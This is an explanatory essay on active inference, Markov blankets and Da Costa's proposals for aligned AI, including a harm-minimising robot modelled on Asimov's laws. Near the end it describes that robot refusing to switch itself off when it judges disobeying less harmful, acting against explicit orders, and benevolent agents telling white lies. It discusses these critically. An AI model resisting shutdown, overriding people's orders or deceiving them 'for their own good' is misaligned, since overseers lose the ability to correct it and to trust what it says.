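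Suppose the blanket in the chain is now at 2. The inside averages about 2 if the blanket has been there for a long time, but is still near 0 if the blanket has only just jumped there after a long time at 0. Conditioning on the present blanket state alone gives an average of about 1.17, which is wrong in both cases. Aguilera and colleagues acknowledge that newer versions of the theory claim only that inference emerges on average, but they doubt that we can learn much about an individual from this. They compare it to the claim that organisms maximise fitness on average, which is of little use for predicting what one animal will do next.

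In the thesis, Da Costa redefines a boundary as a Markov blanket over paths, meaning that the inside and outside are independent once you know the blanket's full history over some period. This repairs the chain because, given that history, the only thing left to explain about the inside is its own noise, which is independent of the outside.

The revision makes blankets easier to find, but the 2021 theorems are about blankets over states. According to the sparse coupling conjecture, a blanket over paths implies a blanket over states in random systems that are sufficiently nonlinear and high-dimensional. The chain is neither nonlinear enough nor high-dimensional enough to be a counterexample to the conjecture.

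The evidence for the conjecture is partial. The thesis cites simulations of a "primordial soup" of interacting particles and of two loosely coupled Lorenz systems (small sets of equations that behave chaotically), which Friston, Da Costa and others studied in *Stochastic Chaos and Markov Blankets*. It also says the conjecture always holds for a class of systems whose noise has memory. But Heins and Da Costa note that the conjecture could fail when the solenoidal coupling between two states depends on a third.

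### Is the blanket a real boundary?

Raja and colleagues argue in *The Markov Blanket Trick* that even if a system has a Markov blanket, the blanket is a feature of a model and shouldn't be treated as a boundary in the world. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues similarly distinguish between using a blanket to reason about the variables in a model and claiming to have found the edge of a living thing, and they argue that success at one doesn't establish the other. Inês Hipólito and Parvizi-Wayne also discussed whether Markov blankets are real or just an instrument on Active Inference Insights.

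The nutrient example supports the critics. The blanket condition treats the inside and the outside the same. The map from inside to outside doubles its input, and an equally good map from outside to inside halves it. By the same reasoning, the water holds beliefs about the bacterium. To say which side is the organism, we have to use something else we know about it.

Ramstead replied to Raja and colleagues in *One person's modus ponens* (2022). The title alludes to a philosophers' saying that where one person accepts an argument's surprising conclusion, another rejects one of its premises. The conclusion here is that even very simple things make inferences.

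In the lecture *When does a dynamical system implement a statistical inference?*, Dalton Sakthivadivel (2026) accepts the conclusion but interprets it modestly. The derivation starts with a system that has a Markov blanket and a steady state away from equilibrium, and assumes that some internal state encodes exactly the right belief about the outside. At that state, free energy equals surprise, so free energy can replace surprise in the equation of motion. Sakthivadivel concludes that every such system can be described as if it were performing Bayesian inference, including a stone, because it stays in stone-like states. On this view, it doesn't matter whether a particle really computes anything as it moves, as long as we are clear about what the description means.

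The replacement is exact only at that internal state. In the nutrient example, free energy and surprise are lowest at the same place, but free energy rises four times as steeply as surprise on either side. Ignoring solenoidal flow, the internal state drifts towards the point where free energy is lowest, at a speed set by surprise.

Sakthivadivel's reason for describing a stone this way is that interactions make complex systems hard to understand, and it helps to study free energy instead of all the couplings. People can test whether the approach is useful on real systems. Da Costa and colleagues suggest recording an organism's internal states, its surroundings and the interface between them over time, checking whether the interface is a Markov blanket, and then looking for a synchronisation map. Their paper uses only simulated data, and they describe explaining real data as an outstanding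 challenge.

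## What Da Costa says about agency and safe AI

Even a stone makes inferences on the broadest reading of Bayesian mechanics, so inference alone can't distinguish agents from other things. *Active Inference As A Model Of Agency* starts from a meaning closer to the ordinary one, in which an agent controls its own actions and uses them to influence its surroundings. Da Costa and three colleagues ask whether we can describe an agent like this without first assuming that it maximises a reward.

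### Behaviour without a given reward

They divide everything that happens into the path of the outside world, s, the agent's observations, o, and its actions, a. One probability distribution, P, covers all three. P(s,o|a) is what the agent predicts will happen if it takes the actions a. P(s,o), with no actions specified, is what it prefers to happen. (Everything also depends on what the agent has observed and done so far, left out here.)

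From the definition of conditional probability,

−log P(a) = E[log P(s|a) − log P(s,o)] + E[log P(o|s,a) − log P(a|s,o)],

where E averages over what the agent predicts under a. The first average is the expected free energy. To get rid of the second, they assume that the agent is "precise", meaning that a detailed enough description of the outside world determines exactly what the agent observes and does. Both probabilities in the second average are then 1, and their logarithms are zero. So the lower an action's expected free energy, the more likely the agent is to take it. They justify the assumption by pointing out that people, unlike small particles, are large enough to obey classical mechanics.

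Suppose a moth flies to a lamp on 80% of nights and away from it on the rest. P(s) then gives 80% to "moth at the lamp", which counts as the moth's preference. Flying to the lamp has an expected free energy of −log 0.8 ≈ 0.22, and flying away has −log 0.2 ≈ 1.61. Turning these back into probabilities gives the original 80% and 20%.

"Preference" here just means how things tend to go when this agent is around. This definition is broad enough that Da Costa and colleagues can say any reinforcement-learning algorithm that meets their assumptions is equivalent to some active-inference agent. But to predict what the moth will do, we need to get its preferences from somewhere other than its behaviour.

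The precision assumption also means that ambiguity is always zero, because if the outside world determines the observations exactly, no uncertainty about them remains once the world is known. Ambiguity matters in models with noisy observations, but then the second average need not be zero. The derivation therefore gives little support to the ambiguity term, which is supposed to make the agent curious.

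### Does the objective make an agent cautious?

Da Costa and colleagues claim that expected free energy makes agents both explore and avoid risk. Their example is a T-maze in which one arm pays $1,000 per step and the other costs $1,000 per step. The agent has two moves and can leave an arm it has entered. By their account, an active-inference agent visits the cue first to learn which arm pays, then collects a guaranteed $1,000. An agent that maximises reward plus information gain rates visiting the cue and trying either arm equally, so it ends up with $2,000, $1,000 or nothing, each with probability one third. A plain reward maximiser picks its first move at random.

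This plain reward maximiser looks only one step ahead. As in the earlier T-maze, it would leave the centre for the reward alone if it planned how to react to what it saw.

A bigger problem with the claim about risk is that the cue and the arms have the same risk. The example uses the payoffs as log preferences. Because the agent doesn't know which arm has the reward, every first move leads to two equally likely states. Their log preferences are both 0 at the cue and +1,000 and −1,000 in an arm, so the average is 0 either way. The ambiguity is also the same, because each state in this maze produces only one observation. Expected free energy therefore gives the agent no reason to choose the cue over an arm.

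Da Costa and colleagues acknowledge that changing the loss to $1,001 would make the reward-based agents choose the cue, but object that tuning rewards by hand is difficult in complex environments. That is true, though someone has to tune an active-inference agent's preferences too. The active-inference objective does guarantee one kind of caution, because any plan that might lead to a state with a preferred probability of zero has infinite risk. This is useful in robot-assisted surgery, for example, if the designer has ruled out the right states.

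They also argue that active inference makes behaviour explainable, because any difference in behaviour between two agents must come from a difference in their models. But by their own equivalence result, this is also true of an opaque reinforcement learner, whose models are implicit. An agent is explainable when its model is written out in a form people can read.

### The sessions and the interview

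The Active Inference Institute's sessions on the 2022 geometry chapter cover another route to the same kind of agent. The last part of the chapter argues that decision-making that preserves a certain information geometry leads to active inference. The Institute doesn't name the speakers, so we can't credit anything in those sessions to Da Costa. Da Costa did speak on the subject at the University of Oxford in 2021, in a talk that started from agents that keep their structure when their surroundings disturb them.

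Safety comes up more directly in ML Street Talk's *Multi Agent Learning*, a 50-minute interview with Tim Scarfe released on 5 November 2023. According to the show notes, Da Costa argued that active inference is easier to explain and safer than black-box AI, because its agents' decisions come from an explicit model. One way to keep the model readable is to draw it as a factor graph, a diagram of which variables affect which. People could then follow the messages between variables that lead to a decision.

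The notes also summarise an argument about core knowledge, the basic assumptions about objects, places and other agents that infants seem to have from birth. An agent that starts with such assumptions has fewer models to consider and should learn from less data. Da Costa's example was work from Josh Tenenbaum's lab, in which artificial agents learned simplified Atari games along much the same path as people.

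### Learning what the world contains

*Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues, 2024, since revised) develops both ideas into a research plan. The agents in the earlier T-maze knew which states existed and had to learn at most some probabilities. In structure learning, an agent also has to work out which hidden variables exist and which of them cause which.

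Ten variables can be connected in more than a trillion ways, even if we ignore their names. Da Costa and colleagues suggest narrowing the possibilities with core knowledge. For example, objects can't affect each other at a distance but agents can, so if two things do, at least one must be an agent. They also want to group models that carry the same information and treat each group as one model, and to build models from a few standard parts.

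One such part describes complicated motion as a series of simple motions. A ball on a pool table follows one simple equation in the open and another at the cushion, and a hidden switch records which one applies. Someone inspecting this model could see why it predicted a bounce, which is much harder with a neural network. Da Costa and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks would probably make such models less readable, but they also suggest using the networks to speed up some inferences.

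### Alignment as fitting someone else's model

An agent that can learn models of the world could also learn models of the people in it. In active inference a person's model includes their preferences, so an AI that had learned the model would know what the person wants. Da Costa and colleagues propose that the AI should then act to fulfil those preferences. They define a person's well-being as

well-being = log P(d),

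where d is the data available to the person and P is the person's own model. Harm is the same quantity with the sign reversed, so harm is surprise. In the earlier bedroom example, feeling cold has a surprise of 1.35 and feeling warm has 0.30, so shutting the window reduces harm by 1.05.

Being aligned with someone then means behaving in ways that are probable under that person's model. Da Costa and colleagues point out that a rock at rest is aligned with a person in this sense but does not help them.

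Another difficulty is that people can get used to bad conditions. For the person in the unheated tent, the cold hardly counts as harm unless P describes what they want rather than what they expect. Da Costa and colleagues say that expectations are preferences in active inference, so learning someone's model shows how to be aligned with them. But to help the person in the tent, the model has to distinguish what they want from what they expect.

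Jan Kulveit, who leads the Alignment of Complex Systems research group, discusses this problem in AXRP's *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*. Kulveit says a system that only minimised prediction error would mostly try to make its surroundings more predictable. Active inference avoids this with "fixed priors", beliefs that evidence can't change. For example, you can't get used to a falling body temperature by revising your expectations, so you put on a jacket. Kulveit calls the term "fixed priors" unfortunate, since a prior is normally something you update.

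Kulveit also thinks that if the brain uses the same machinery for predicting and wanting, people will confuse the two and do some wishful thinking by default. If so, an AI that learned a person's model perfectly would still have to work out which parts were forecasts and which were wishes. Kulveit, who wasn't responding to Da Costa's proposal, is sympathetic to the search for a "physics of agency" but doubts whether the free-energy principle can explain as much as its supporters hope.

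### A robot that minimises harm

Da Costa and colleagues illustrate their proposal with Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. Under these laws, a robot must not harm a human or allow one to come to harm, must obey humans unless this conflicts with the First Law, and must protect itself unless this conflicts with either of the first two. The researchers don't offer the laws as a practical solution, and they note that Asimov used them to explore how simple rules fail.

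For the First Law, they take expected free energy and remove every external variable except the harm to one person, h:

G = D[Q(h|a) ‖ C(h)] + E[−log P(o|h)].

Q is the harm the robot predicts if it takes action a, and C is the distribution of harm it prefers. The second term is ambiguity, which leads the robot to prefer observations that clearly show how the person is doing. A robot might therefore ask what you meant before carrying out a vague request.

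They suggest a C that falls exponentially as harm rises, so that C(h) ∝ exp(−λh). Up to a constant, risk is then λ times the expected harm, minus the entropy of the harm. Suppose the robot must choose between a certain harm of 1 and a coin flip between 0 and 2.5. With λ = 1, the certain harm has a risk of 1 and the coin flip has a lower risk of 1.25 − 0.69 = 0.56. The robot therefore flips the coin, even though this does more harm on average and could do much more, for the same reason that the earlier agent gave up a sure reward for a gamble.

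If λ is above about 2.77, the robot chooses the certain harm. But even with a very large λ it only minimises average harm, so it would still choose a coin flip between harms of 0 and 1.9 over the certain harm. For the robot to avoid large harms more strongly, C has to fall faster than exponentially. Da Costa and colleagues also mention setting a threshold for acceptable well-being, which could have the same effect. Either way, the robot's caution comes from the designer's choice of C.

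When several people are involved, they suggest giving each person the same preferred distribution and multiplying the distributions together. If the distributions are exponential, this amounts to adding up everyone's harm, so one person suffering 10 units counts the same as ten people suffering 1 unit each. They describe the choice of joint distribution as an ethical and societal question beyond the paper's scope.

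The other two laws are supposed to emerge from the First. People are surprised when a robot disobeys them, and surprise counts as harm, so the robot learns to obey. It also learns to protect itself, because it can't prevent harm if it no longer exists.

In Asimov's version, obedience always comes before self-protection. In Da Costa and colleagues' version, both depend on the robot's estimate of harm. A robot told to switch itself off has a reason to refuse if it estimates that its absence would do more harm than its disobedience. They accept that such a robot would do what it judges best for people even against their explicit orders, and suggest limiting what it can do until it understands people well enough. That is sensible, but it requires a reliable way to tell when the robot has reached that point, and a limit that it can't remove.

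The robot's preferences could also change. C depends on past data, which they present as an advantage because the robot can learn its preferences. But learning by maximising evidence pulls a model towards what it has already seen. A robot in a field hospital sees a lot of harm, and if C shifted to fit, the robot would come to treat harm as normal. They do call the First Law a hard constraint, so presumably at least part of C should stay fixed, much like Kulveit's fixed priors. The designers would have to set that part, as evolution set those priors in people.

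### Reading preferences from behaviour

All of this depends on the robot getting the person's model right. If someone leaves a window open on a cold night, they may like the cold, or they may think the window is shut. Da Costa and colleagues acknowledge that several structures can fit equally well even with unlimited data. They propose keeping several candidates, each with a probability, and asking questions that would distinguish between them. They note that researchers in computational psychiatry already choose between models of a patient in a similar way.

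This is much better than committing to one guess, but it works only if a good model is among the candidates. Two models can also make the same predictions about everything a person has done so far but different predictions about a situation nobody has been in before. An AI that could do new things would create many such situations.

Da Costa and colleagues say that even a perfect model of someone doesn't give an AI a reason to help them, and that a competitive agent could use the same understanding to manipulate or deceive people. They would therefore build benevolence into the agent's preferences. They add that a benevolent agent might still deceive people for their own good, as with white lies.

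Da Costa and colleagues also consider alignment without an understanding of other minds. The bacteria in your gut are mostly aligned with you, though they presumably have no theory about what you think. In a "free-energy equilibrium", the agents in a group maximise their well-being given how they interact. This extends the Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can do better by changing only their own strategy, to agents with limited reasoning. In some simulations, populations reach such an equilibrium when all the agents share the same model and preferences, though this may take as long as evolution does. People and AI systems may have different models and preferences, and Da Costa and colleagues say that the simulations need to be extended to agents that learn their own preferences.

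### What the game-playing systems show

Da Costa and colleagues say no one has yet developed an agent that can represent others with different models. As evidence that parts of the plan are feasible, they point to a system that plays simple video games.

*AXIOM* (2025), by Conor Heins, Toon Van de Maele, Alexander Tschantz and colleagues, many of them at VERSES, describes this system. Da Costa, who also works there, is not an author. AXIOM groups pixels into objects and sorts the objects into types. It learns a set of simple motions, such as falling and bouncing, that all objects share, and predicts which motion comes next from the player's action and whatever is nearby. When nothing in the model explains an observation, AXIOM adds a new component, and it occasionally merges redundant ones.

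Heins and colleagues tested AXIOM on ten games they had designed, with single-colour shapes and 10,000 steps of play per game. They report that it outperformed popular deep reinforcement-learning systems with this amount of data. AXIOM normally learns how close two objects have to be to interact. It scored higher on most games when someone set this distance by hand, but the distance had to be tuned for each game.

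*Gradient-Free De Novo Learning* (Friston, Parr and colleagues, 2025) gives a more detailed account of learning from scratch. Da Costa is a co-author, and nine of the ten authors have VERSES affiliations. The team built one small game, on a screen of 12 by 9 pixels, in which a paddle hits a ball at targets while avoiding bombs.

The system first used 10,000 frames of random play to learn which parts of the screen belonged together. It then trained on about 170 games of 100 frames, all chosen because they included a reward. After each game it kept only the states on a path to or from a reward, and it removed transitions into punished states. When it started choosing its own moves, it played perfectly from the first game, with the maximum of 11 rewards and no losses in 200 frames. But when Friston and colleagues stopped the training on rewarded games earlier, the system began missing the ball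 after about 200 frames.

Removing punished states from the model is a simple form of safety, and it is easy to see why the system avoids them. But the system can only rule out a punishment it has already observed. Friston and colleagues note that it may miss very rare transitions that never occurred in training. In a game this loses a point, but for a robot even one example of the worst outcome may be unacceptable.

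The result also gives some idea of how readable such models are. Even after pruning, the model of this tiny game had 986 high-level states, and its transition table had room for 8.7 million entries. You can look up any entry, which you can't usefully do with a neural network's weights, but the states have no names, so a person would have to work out what each one means. A model of a household, let alone of the people in it, would be far larger.

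Neither system tests the alignment proposal, because neither has to infer what another agent believes or wants. According to *Natural Building Blocks for Structured World Models* (Da Costa, Ansari and colleagues, 2025), this approach has achieved interpretability and learning from little data, and has partly achieved scaling and structure learning. Safety demonstrations and theoretical guarantees are still future work.
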